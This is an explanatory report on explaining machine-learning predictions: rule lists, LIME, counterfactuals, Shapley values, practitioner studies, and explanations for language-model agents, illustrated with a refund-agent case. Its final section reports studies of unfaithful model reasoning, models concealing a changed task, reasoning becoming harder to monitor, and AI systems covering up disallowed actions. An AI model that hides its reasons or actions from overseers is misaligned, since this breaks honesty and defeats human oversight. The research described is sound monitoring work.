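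When a generative system feeds into a decision, teams can go back to the older metrics. Suppose a language model summarises CVs and a recruiter uses the summaries to choose whom to interview. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) shows that a model can perform equally well for different groups and still lead to the selection of fewer Black and Hispanic candidates than white ones. To catch this, a team could run the whole process on realistic applications and compare selection rates, rather than score only the quality of the summaries. The paper also shows that results from single questions may not hold in longer conversations, and that users can change how fairly the model behaves by changing its randomness settings. The team would therefore need to test the summariser with the settings and kinds of conversation its recruiters use.

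## Which predictive models need a separate explanation?

Predictive models output a score or a class, such as a 30% risk that a borrower will default. A person can read a short rule list or a small linear model and see how it reaches its output. Nobody can do this with a large ensemble of decision trees or a deep neural network, so explaining one of their outputs requires a separate, post-hoc method. Whether anyone needs that explanation depends on what the output is used for.

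### What a person can read directly

| Model | What a person can read | What makes it unreadable | What helps then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule list or decision tree | The conditions that led to the output | Hundreds of conditions | A shorter list, or showing only the conditions that applied |
| Linear model | The weight of each feature | Hundreds of features, or features with no plain meaning | Fewer and clearer features, or a list of the largest contributions |
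| Additive model | A curve for each feature | Jagged curves and many combined terms | Smoother curves and fewer terms |
| Boosted tree ensemble | Single trees, but not their sum | Hundreds of trees | LIME, counterfactuals or Shapley values |
| Deep network | The arithmetic, but not its meaning | Many layers, and inputs such as pixels | The same methods, or a map of the parts of an image that mattered |

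A rule list is a series of if-then statements that a person checks in order. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes one that an algorithm learned from records of defendants in Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. A defence lawyer could apply the list by hand and object that a 19-year-old man with no record should not count as high-risk.

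A decision tree arranges similar conditions as branches. Rudin says that older algorithms may produce 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. A person can still find which of 200 listed rules applied, but that rule applied only because none of the earlier ones did, and nobody can keep them all in mind.

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The simplest kind is a scoring system with whole-number points, and doctors have developed hundreds of them. Rudin describes one that predicts rearrest within three years. It adds one point for at least two prior arrests and one for being 18 to 24 on release, and subtracts one for being 40 or over. A 22-year-old who meets only the first two conditions scores 2, for a predicted risk of 73%. A 45-year-old with the same record scores 0, for a predicted risk of 27%.

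Linear models stop being readable when they have too many features. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that if hundreds of features contribute to a prediction, nobody can be expected to understand it, even if they can see every weight. Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, an assessment catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, also require the features themselves to be interpretable before they count a linear model as interpretable. For example, a large weight on a feature called "customer factor 12" would not help a loan officer understand a prediction.

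A generalised additive model replaces each weight with a curve. The curve for age might stay flat until 60 and then climb, and a doctor can check that shape against what she knows. Some versions add terms for pairs of features, which software can draw as contour maps. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that these maps are often too irregular for practitioners to interpret. Koike restricted each map to a simple bell-shaped surface. On six datasets, the restricted models were about as accurate as standard additive models and close in accuracy to models with unrestricted pairs.

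A boosted ensemble builds small trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it, and adds up their outputs. Any single tree is readable but contributes only a small part of the prediction.

A deep network passes its inputs through many layers of weighted sums. A person could do the arithmetic, but Poretschkin and colleagues say it is unclear what such models' calculations mean in human terms. For images, developers often use saliency maps to explain a network's output. These maps highlight the parts of a picture that most affected the output, but they don't show how the network used those parts. In one of Rudin's examples, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same on a single photo.

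Some models are unreadable only because their owners keep them secret. People affected by such a model need it to be published rather than explained by a separate method. According to Rudin, the documentation of COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending, indicates that the model would be interpretable if its developer published it.

### LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which explains a single output of a complex model, such as a network's classification of an email as spam. It does this by fitting a simple model to the complex model's behaviour on similar inputs.

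1. Describe the email in terms a person can understand, such as the words it contains.
2. Make several thousand copies, each with a random selection of words removed.
3. Run the network on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight, with the highest weights for the copies closest to the original.
5. Fit a linear model to the results, allowing it only a few words.

The last step chooses the linear model that makes this total as small as possible:

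Sum over all copies of: closeness × (network's output − linear model's output)²

The weights in the linear model are the explanation. A large positive weight on "winner" means that removing the word tends to make the network less confident that the email is spam.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a model that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The model classified 94% of the test posts correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The test posts had the same pattern, so the accuracy score did not reveal the problem. A developer who saw only that score would have released a model that was likely to fail on posts from other sources.

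A LIME explanation holds only near the input it explains. If the model's behaviour curves sharply even there, no straight line will fit it. LIME also can't reveal anything outside the terms chosen in the first step. For example, removing patches of a picture won't show that a model labels photos "retro" because of their sepia tint. The copies are also random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that this sampling adds uncertainty to the explanation. There is also no standard way to decide how quickly the weights should fall with distance.

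Rudin objects more broadly to explaining one model with another, because the second model can reproduce the first one's outputs while using different features. Her example is ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS. Journalists fitted a linear model that included race to the COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. COMPAS may instead have depended on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. LIME is less prone to this error because it changes the inputs and reruns the original model, so a feature the model doesn't use should get a weight near zero.

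### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different output. For example, a bank could tell a rejected applicant, "If you had $1,000 less debt, you would have qualified for the loan."

1. Set the output it wants to reach, in this case approval.
2. Decide which features may change, and how to compare changes of different kinds, such as $1,000 of debt and a year of employment.
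3. Search for the smallest change that leads to approval while everything else stays the same.
4. Rerun the model on the changed application to confirm the result.
5. Repeat the search to find other, different changes that would also work.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, recommend offering several counterfactuals, because the closest one may require changing something the applicant can't change, such as her age. They also suggest changing related features together, such as income and career, so that each counterfactual describes a realistic situation.

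The applicant can use a counterfactual without understanding the model, and anyone who can run the model can check the counterfactual. But a counterfactual covers only part of the model's behaviour. If changing an applicant's race in the data changes the decision, the decision depended on race. Finding a counterfactual that changes the applicant's debt but not their race doesn't show that race was irrelevant, since both may have mattered.

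Image classifiers are harder to explain, because the smallest change to an image that flips the output is often many faint, scattered alterations that no person would notice, and seeing them doesn't help anyone understand the output.

Rudin objects that the smallest change differs from person to person. Cutting debt by $1,000 may be easy for one applicant and impossible for another who could more easily find a better job, and the bank's data may not show which change is easier for whom. Offering several options partly addresses this. A counterfactual can also become outdated when the bank retrains its model. An applicant who spends the winter paying off $1,000 may find that she still doesn't qualify under a model retrained in the spring.

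### Shapley values

Shapley values divide the credit for a prediction among the features. They come from game theory, where they share out a team's winnings among its players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) adapted them into a method called SHAP.

Suppose a model uses income and debt to predict whether an applicant will default. Its average prediction is 0.20 when neither feature is known, 0.30 when only income is known, 0.50 when only debt is known, and 0.80 when both are known. SHAP divides the rise from 0.20 to 0.80 between income and debt.

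The Shapley value method adds the features one at a time and records how much each one changes the prediction. That change can depend on the order in which the features are added, so the method tries every order and averages the changes for each feature.

| Order | Change from income | Change from debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 | 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 |
| Debt, then income | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 | 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 |
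| Average | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Income gets a credit of 0.20 and debt 0.40. Added to the starting value of 0.20, they give the prediction of 0.80.

These totals don't show the interaction between income and debt. Income alone raises the prediction by 0.10 and debt alone raises it by 0.30, but together they raise it by 0.60. SHAP splits the extra 0.20 equally, which gives income 0.20 and debt 0.40. A loan officer who saw only those two values would not know that a third of the increase came from the combination.

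With M features, the credit for any one of them is:

Credit = sum over every set S of the other features of: |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M! × (prediction with S and the feature − prediction with S alone)

Here |S| is the number of features in S, and the factorials give the share of orders in which exactly those features come before the one being credited. With two features, each share is one half. Lundberg and Lee show that, among methods that add up a credit for each feature, only this formula has three properties: the credits add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature's credit never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

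Seven features have 128 possible sets, but 20 have more than a million, so software usually estimates the credits from a sample. One version, Kernel SHAP, uses a regression much like LIME's but derives the weights from the three properties instead of using a rule of thumb, as LIME does.

Most models can't run with a feature missing, so SHAP averages the predictions over many possible values of that feature. To keep this manageable, software often assumes that the features are independent. If income and debt tend to rise together, some of the averaged cases will be combinations that almost never occur, such as a tiny income with a million-dollar mortgage.

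For a linear model with independent features, a feature's credit is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the feature's average. A bank with a small linear model can therefore calculate the credits by hand.

None of these numbers shows what causes people to default. Debt's credit of 0.40 is a share of the difference between this prediction and the average one. It also doesn't measure how much the model's output would change if her debt changed. The prediction drops by 0.50, from 0.80 to 0.30, if her debt becomes unknown, and might drop by a different amount if her debt were zero. Paying off the debt might not make her a safer borrower either. If she borrowed because she lost her job, and the job loss threatens her repayments, a gift from a relative that cleared the debt would improve her score more than her chance of repaying.

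The same is true of counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues give the example of someone who believes that a person is trustworthy because he is a Capricorn. The believer might think otherwise if the man had been born in July, but that would only show how the believer judges people, not whether star signs affect trustworthiness.

### How data scientists use these tools

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested whether data scientists could use interpretability tools to find faults. They took US census data from 1994, planted common errors in it and trained models to predict who earned more than $50,000. They watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company each examine a model. Six were given an additive model with its curves, and five were given a boosted ensemble with SHAP charts.

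On average, the participants noticed between two and three of the six problems the researchers were looking for. To create one of these problems, the researchers had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, as a careless analyst might do to fill in missing values, so predicted income jumped at that age. Only four of the 11 participants found this suspicious. Another participant wrote that they were not sure why 38 had the strongest effect, "but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". Participants still rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Several trusted the tools partly because they were public and popular.

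The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and models. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to matter most. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less willing to deploy it and no more likely to mention a suspicion. About two thirds of all participants leaned towards deployment. No more than 6% could accurately describe what the score on any of the charts meant.

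People with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Participants read the additive model's charts more accurately than the SHAP charts and found them less tiring. This supports choosing a readable model, although some of the difference may come from how the two software packages draw their charts. Several of the researchers work at Microsoft, which develops the additive-model package. Survey participants could not explore the data themselves, so some might have caught more errors at work. Still, the results are better evidence of what people do with explanations than interviews are, because the researchers knew which errors were there to find.

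Two methods may also explain the same prediction differently. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

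Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, on four datasets. For a network trained on COMPAS data with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods seemed to agree most on which features were in the top five, but two random rankings of seven features would share 71% of their top five on average. On news articles, most pairs agreed on the position of fewer than one in ten of the top words. On images, however, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely.

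Some disagreement between explanation methods is harmless because they measure different things. A gradient method measures how much the output would change if a feature changed slightly, while SHAP compares the applicant with the average. If a model gives income a large weight and the applicant's income is exactly average, a gradient method may rank income first while SHAP assigns it no contribution, and both are correct. The disagreement becomes a problem when a data scientist shows a customer one of these lists as "the reasons".

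In an online study, Krishna and colleagues asked 25 other participants, about half of them academics, which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. Participants often chose the method with the better theory or the more recent paper, or the explanation that matched their intuition. Fourteen said they encountered disagreements between explanations in their own work. Of these, seven used a personal rule of thumb, five had no way to resolve the disagreement, and two proposed measuring faithfulness. Krishna and colleagues report that 12 of the 14 (86%) had no principled approach.

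A more recent survey suggests that checking explanations is still a problem. For the position paper *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that used post-hoc explanations. Feature attribution, which includes LIME and SHAP, was the most common choice, selected by 70.6% of respondents. More respondents chose methods because they were easy to implement (52.9%) than because they had rigorous research behind them (29.4%). When asked about difficulties, 44.1% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

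The most common check, also used by 44.1%, was to compare the explanation with expert knowledge. This tests whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful to the model. For example, an expert would have found it absurd that a model identified atheists by the word "Posting", but that explanation was accurate and the model was flawed. A method that listed "God" and "church" instead would have passed the check and hidden the flaw.

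Only three respondents (8.8%) named regulatory compliance as a goal. Most wanted to understand their data, increase trust or debug a model. This is weak evidence about companies, because 70.6% of the respondents were academics and only 17.6% worked in industry. Three quarters said that explanations had helped them moderately or significantly, but people who found them useless had less reason to respond.

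Moshkovitz and colleagues left out nine respondents who had used only interpretable models. Seven of these nine said their method helped significantly, compared with 15 of the 34 who were included. Nine people are too few to support a conclusion, and they probably had easier problems. Rudin, who has long argued for interpretable models, co-wrote the paper.

### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

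Post-hoc methods would be largely unnecessary if readable models were always as accurate as the alternatives. Rudin calls it a myth that more accurate models must be less interpretable. The claim is mainly about structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a natural meaning, such as age or number of arrests. Rudin says complex and simple models often perform about equally well on such data after proper preparation.

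One piece of evidence is that the three-rule list was about as accurate on the Florida data as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The comparison is limited because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it may be less accurate than a good machine-learning model. However, Rudin also cites studies in which standard machine-learning methods predicted reoffending no better than interpretable ones. Long questionnaires are also more likely to contain errors. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

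Rudin also argues that readable models can end up more accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team improved accuracy much more by reading the models to find and correct errors in the data.

Two of the studies of explanation tools also happened to compare models on structured data.

| Data | Readable model | Other models |
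|---|---|---|
| Census incomes (Kaur and colleagues) | Additive model, 90.7% | Boosted trees, 90.4% |
| COMPAS risk groups (Krishna and colleagues) | Logistic regression, 84% | Boosted trees, 83%; random forest, 82%; network, 84% |
| German loan applicants (Krishna and colleagues) | Logistic regression, 74% | Boosted trees, 69%; random forest, 75%; network, 70% |

Logistic regression is a linear model that outputs a probability, and a random forest averages many trees. The readable models match or nearly match the others, but neither group of researchers was trying to maximize accuracy. The test set of German applicants had only 200 people, so the five-point gap between logistic regression and boosted trees amounts to ten people and could be due to chance.

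Larger comparisons are less favourable to the simplest models. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested an elaborate additive model against about 30 other methods on TALENT, a large collection of structured datasets. The model ranked in the top third. They also report that its additive structure was an advantage over LightGBM, a leading boosted-tree program, when the test data differed from the training data. This would matter to a bank whose applicants change during a recession. However, some of the model's terms combine features, and these are harder to read than curves for single features.

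*XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network designed to be interpretable. The network was more accurate than the standard interpretable models on nearly every dataset tested, though logistic regression matched it on one. It was slightly less accurate than boosted trees on several.

There is a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy when many features act in combination. Suppose a drug is dangerous only for patients who are old, dehydrated and taking a second drug. An additive model that gives each feature its own curve can't represent this, and adding terms for pairs only partly helps. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) confirms that additive models lose accuracy on data dominated by such interactions, although they remain competitive with neural networks on structured data, especially small datasets. It also reports that boosted trees generally outperform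 deep networks on structured data, so a team that needs more accuracy may not need a deep network.

The trade-off is clearest for images, sound and other raw data, because a single pixel means nothing alone. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought large gains in computer vision. She proposes making the networks partly interpretable, though not readable as a whole, for example by having them compare parts of a new image with known cases.

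Even Rudin's rule lists give up some accuracy for brevity. The algorithm behind them looks for the list with the lowest value of:

Share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces errors by at least one percentage point. Rudin's argument is best understood as a claim that interpretable models usually lose little accuracy on structured data, and the evidence mostly supports that. The extra labour is a bigger drawback, because finding the best short list of rules is a hard computational problem and someone who knows the subject has to decide which features make sense. Rudin thinks this effort is worthwhile when a flawed model could do serious harm.

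### Should the model or the stakes decide?

Poretschkin and colleagues base the need for an explanation on how a model is used, whereas a common rule is that complex models need explanations and simple ones don't. In their catalogue, assessors rate an application's need for transparency, meaning technical insight into how the model works, as low, medium or high. The need is high if the application would be useless, unsafe or unlawful without that insight. If the need is low, the assessor can skip the rest of the transparency chapter, whatever the type of model.

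Their example of a use that hardly needs explanation is speech recognition. The software may well run on a deep network, but someone dictating a message has little reason to care why it transcribed a word correctly or incorrectly. A doctor using software to read X-rays does need to know what it detected, for instance from marks on the tissue it classified as abnormal. If a customer objects to a poor credit score, a bank employee may need to know why the model produced it.

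Whether a model needs a separate explanation depends only partly on the stakes. Suppose a doctor dictates a prescription and the software transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty". The patient could die, but explaining which sound frequencies caused the error would not help the doctor, who needs to see the number on the screen and correct it. Poretschkin and colleagues make a similar point about doors that open by facial recognition. If the system turns an employee away, a guard can check her face without knowing which features the software got wrong.

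A better test is whether someone can tell that an output is wrong without knowing the reason for it. People can usually do this for a transcript or a face match. Hardly anyone can do it for a loan decision, because a rejected applicant never gets the chance to show that she would have repaid, so the reasons are almost the only thing she can dispute. An X-ray falls in between, since a radiologist can examine the image herself. Marking the tissue on the image speeds this up, but Moshkovitz and colleagues note that the mark may only point to a lesion she has already found, without helping her decide what it is.

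Developers may need explanations even when users don't. Someone using dictation software can correct a wrong word without knowing why it appeared, but the developers have to find out why the software keeps making the same mistake.

If somebody needs the reasons for a prediction, how to supply them depends on the type of model. Rudin would use a readable model for every high-stakes decision, and has not yet found such a decision that required a black box. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) takes the same position. Poretschkin and colleagues do allow complex models with post-hoc explanations, but the developer must document which models it considered and why it did not choose an interpretable one.

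An advantage of a readable model is that people can see what it leaves out. According to Rudin, COMPAS does not consider the seriousness of the current crime, and many judges may not know this. A judge reading the three-rule list would notice such an omission at once. With a SHAP chart, which covers only the features a model uses, she would have to think of the missing one herself.

Rudin proposes that any organisation introducing a black-box model should have to report how accurate an interpretable model is on the same task, which would make the choice between them easier to defend. A bank, for example, could train an additive model and a boosted ensemble on the same loan records. If their accuracy differed by only a fraction of a percentage point, the bank would have little reason to use the ensemble. If the ensemble were much more accurate, the bank could use it and give rejected applicants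 counterfactuals that staff had confirmed by rerunning the model. A hospital choosing software to read X-rays may find no interpretable model worth comparing, in which case the radiologist's examination of the image remains the main safeguard.

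## What counts as an explanation for language models and agents?

Methods such as LIME and Shapley values divide the credit for one output among a fixed list of inputs. A language model that answers a customer has no such list, and its output is text. Practitioners therefore rely on other evidence: the reasons the model writes, the sources it cites, a log of its actions, reruns with one input changed, and measurements of its internal activity. Reruns are the most direct evidence of what caused an output. The model's own reasons are the easiest to get, but people are also most likely to mistake them for the cause.

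A hypothetical case helps to compare these kinds of evidence. A customer asks a shop's refund agent for her money back on a coat. The agent refuses, citing clause 4.2 of the shop's policy, which rules out refunds on sale items after 14 days.

### Why scores for single features fit poorly

The refund agent's input may run to thousands of words, including its instructions, the policy, the order record and the conversation. Scoring each word would not help much, because the "not" in "not refundable" means nothing outside its sentence. Deleting words at random, as LIME does, produces garbled text unlike the agent's real inputs. Scores for whole passages make more sense, but clause 4.2 matters only in combination with the order date.

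These methods also need a single number to explain. A credit model outputs a score, but the agent outputs text and could word the same refusal in many ways. A method could explain why the agent's next word was "unfortunately", but that may not explain the refusal, since an approval with a delay might contain the same word.

An agent's result also depends on a series of steps. Suppose the agent opened the wrong order in its second step and refused the refund in its sixth. Scores for the sixth step might correctly point to the date on the order record without showing that the order belonged to someone else.

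Some researchers still adapt feature scores to language models. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares feature scores put into words with explanations that models write themselves. It judges both by counterfactual simulatability, or how well an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do when its input changes. A manager could apply the same test to any explanation of the refund decision.

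### The model's stated reasoning

A language model writes its reasons one word or part of a word at a time, like all its text, and each new word depends on the text so far. Reasoning models produce a long chain of thought before they answer, so the chain can influence the answer, whereas a reason given afterwards cannot. Both kinds of text may leave out things that affected the answer.

In the refund case, the agent's reasoning might include the claims that the coat was on sale, that 20 days have passed and that clause 4.2 applies. A manager can check each of these claims, but she cannot tell from them whether the agent would have refused anyway because the order record describes the customer as a frequent complainer.

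Researchers often measure the faithfulness of a model's stated reasoning by asking it a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In the best-known study of this kind, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026).

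Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Given 498 questions and six kinds of hint, the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the reasoning as openly using the hint in 70% of these cases. The rate ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It did not consistently rise with model size, but it varied greatly with the kind of hint.

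| Hint | Share of switched answers whose reasoning openly used it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 36% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 54% |
| Data attached to the question gives this as the answer | 70% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 78% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79% |

The low rates for the first two hints are a concern for customer service, because customers apply the same kinds of pressure. A customer might tell the refund agent that it approved her request last week, or that her lawyer disagrees with its reading of the policy.

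The percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure faithfulness. Young found a rate of 75% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the earlier figure, and attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A second method, which first searched the reasoning for telltale phrases, gave a rate of 97% for the professor hint instead of 54%. Young also ran each question only once with each hint, so some models may have switched answers by chance.

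Customers may see a less complete explanation than the company can. A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 88% of the models' reasoning but only 29% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. The simpler explanation for the gap is that multiple-choice answers leave little room for reasons, although Young suggests that models suppress the information.

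Agents raise a further problem because much of their information comes from tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 downloadable models questions about topics such as a county's vote on resettling refugees. They included evidence of the user's preferences, either in the user's message or in a document returned by a tool. Among the answers that followed the preference, they measured how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

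All 15 models recorded that decision less often when the preference came from a tool, even though the text was identical. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The models also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. Gema and colleagues used only cases in which the model took no firm position without the cue, which reduced the risk that an answer matched the preference by coincidence. The result suggests that the refund agent's reasoning may be least complete about the order record, where a note on the customer's past complaints would appear.

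Reasoning can also look responsible while hiding a change of task. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines cases where models override an instruction to stay faithful to a source. GPT-4o's reasoning typically discussed the document's structure and never mentioned the override. Claude's reasoning looked careful, but the model had replaced the assigned task with a safety evaluation, and a reader could not detect the replacement without seeing the original instruction.

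A model's stated reasons can leave out some influences on its answer and still be informative about the rest. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), one model tried to predict how another would answer a related question, with and without the other model's explanation of its original answer. The explanations improved the predictions for every model tested.

Researchers disagree less about how the faithfulness of models' reasoning is changing. Lanham et al. (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, inserted mistakes into models' reasoning to see whether the answers changed. The models relied heavily on the written reasoning for some tasks and hardly at all for others, and larger models were less faithful on most tasks. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found an improvement in reasoning models, which described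 the cues that influenced them much more reliably than ordinary models did.

That improvement may not last. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI studied two abilities that could make written reasoning less informative: solving problems without writing the steps down, and controlling what the written steps contain. Better initial training on text and some changes in model design increased the first ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase the second. Both abilities are imperfect measures, but the researchers conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

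*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic, where Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Cited sources

Some systems search a set of documents, place the relevant passages in the model's input and instruct the model to cite them. A model can also cite sources from memory, but those sources may not exist. Either way, a reader can look for the source and, if it exists, check whether it supports the statement.

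A citation gives a justification for a decision, which may differ from its cause. The customer can read clause 4.2 and object that her coat was never on sale, and her objection is equally valid if the agent refused for another reason. But even if the clause supports the refusal, the agent's decision may not have depended on it.

The most misleading citations point to a real source on the right subject that does not support the claim. Automatic checks often miss these errors. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested how well 14 configurations of leading models check citations. They caught 93% to 100% of what they should have flagged in easy cases, but only 52% to 83% in hard ones. They also raised false alarms on 5% to 52% of the cases they should have passed. Claude Opus 4.6 had the fewest false alarms but caught only 54% of the hard cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 83% with false alarms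 on 12%. A shop with a short refund policy would do better to show the customer the exact clause, since she can read it in a few seconds.

### Logs of actions

The software that connects an agent to its tools can log each action, along with the information sent, the result and the time. Ordinary code writes this log, so it does not depend on the agent's account of itself. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. An action log is a large part of that evidence, and it can reveal mistakes and unauthorised actions even if the agent's reasoning never mentions them.

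In the refund case, the log would show that the agent opened the order, retrieved the policy and sent a refusal. If it opened the wrong order, a manager could see that at once. However, even if the agent read clause 4.2 before refusing, the clause may not be why it refused.

A log can show what a model did without showing why. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a test from Anthropic's early audit of Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The log showed that the model had departed from the tool's result, but a reader would have had to guess why.

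A log's usefulness depends on what it includes and how well the company protects it. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* shows why a log should include the original instructions. Lindsey reports that AI systems, including Claude, have tried to cover up disallowed actions, which is a good reason to keep the log where the agent cannot edit it.

### Reruns with one input changed

To find out whether something affected an output, a team can run the system many times on the same input, change only that thing, and run it the same number of times again. The team needs many runs because an agent may act differently each time. The shop's engineers would do this in a copy of the system that cannot pay out real money.

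Suppose they replay the coat case 20 times with clause 4.2 in the policy and 20 times without it. The agent refuses the refund 18 times with the clause and 3 times without it.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reason | The agent told the customer that clause 4.2 rules out a refund | Whether the clause affected the decision |
| Log | The agent opened the order and read the clause before refusing | Whether it would have refused without the clause |
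| Reruns | Removing the clause cut refusals from 18 in 20 to 3 in 20 | Whether the agent applied the clause correctly, and what else affected the decision |

Allowing for chance, the true refusal rate could be between about 70% and 97% with the clause, and between 5% and 36% without it. The clause therefore has a large effect, although 20 runs are too few to measure it precisely. If the agent had refused 17 times without the clause, the stated reason and the log for the original case would have been the same, but the reason would have been misleading.

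In the reruns, the agent approved the refund twice with the clause in place, so two customers with identical claims could get different answers. A manager couldn't learn this from the stated reason or the log, and might care more about it than about why this customer was refused.

Even if the clause mattered, other things may also have influenced the refusal. Suppose the engineers restore the clause, delete the note about frequent complaints, and the agent now refuses only eight times in 20. The stated reason would then be true but seriously incomplete. The reruns also can't show whether the refusal was right. If the coat was faulty and the law entitles the customer to a refund, the decision was wrong even though the agent gave its actual reason.

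In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of investigation. Their system samples 30 responses to each prompt, and a language model picks out unexpected behaviour. An agent then tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, and another model reviews the evidence.

In one case, the names of the inputs caused Google's Gemma-3-27B to misread a short piece of code that picks a random number. In 26 of 30 responses, the model gave the range of results for "randomNum(10, 2)" as 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. When the investigating agent renamed the inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

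A full investigation cost one to two dollars with an expensive model and less than a tenth of that with a cheaper one. A shop could easily afford this for a disputed refund or a recurring fault, though probably not for every conversation.

Reruns can mislead if an edit changes more than one thing. Deleting clause 4.2, for example, also shortens the policy and leaves a gap in the numbering. Changing "14 days" to "60 days" would be a cleaner test, since the agent should then approve the refund. Some behaviour is also too unstable to explain. Karvonen and colleagues found that trivial rewording could change a character's name in a story from Sarah to Anna. When they built their test set, they counted an edit as effective only if it changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points. They treated the measured results as facts but assumed many of the written explanations based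 on them were partly wrong.

### Readings of internal activity

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translate these into English with a natural language autoencoder, which consists of two modified copies of the model. The first copy turns an activation into a written description. The second sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training reduces the average of:

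(original activation − reconstructed activation)²

Training favours informative descriptions because losing important information makes reconstruction harder. The finished autoencoders captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. The formula doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the developers first trained both copies on summaries of ordinary text.

These readings can suggest causes that the model never writes down. In the arithmetic test, they indicated that Claude had worked out 491 before using the tool and then returned to that answer. A separate method of tracing the model's computations supported this. When an early version of the model answered an English message in Russian, the readings showed it fixating on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers then found the likely source in faulty training examples that paired translated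 English questions with untranslated replies.

The descriptions often include invented details. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, as were claims that recurred across neighbouring words. They could check claims about the text by reading it, but they had no such check on claims about what the model believed. They therefore recommend using the descriptions to form hypotheses and testing these by other means.

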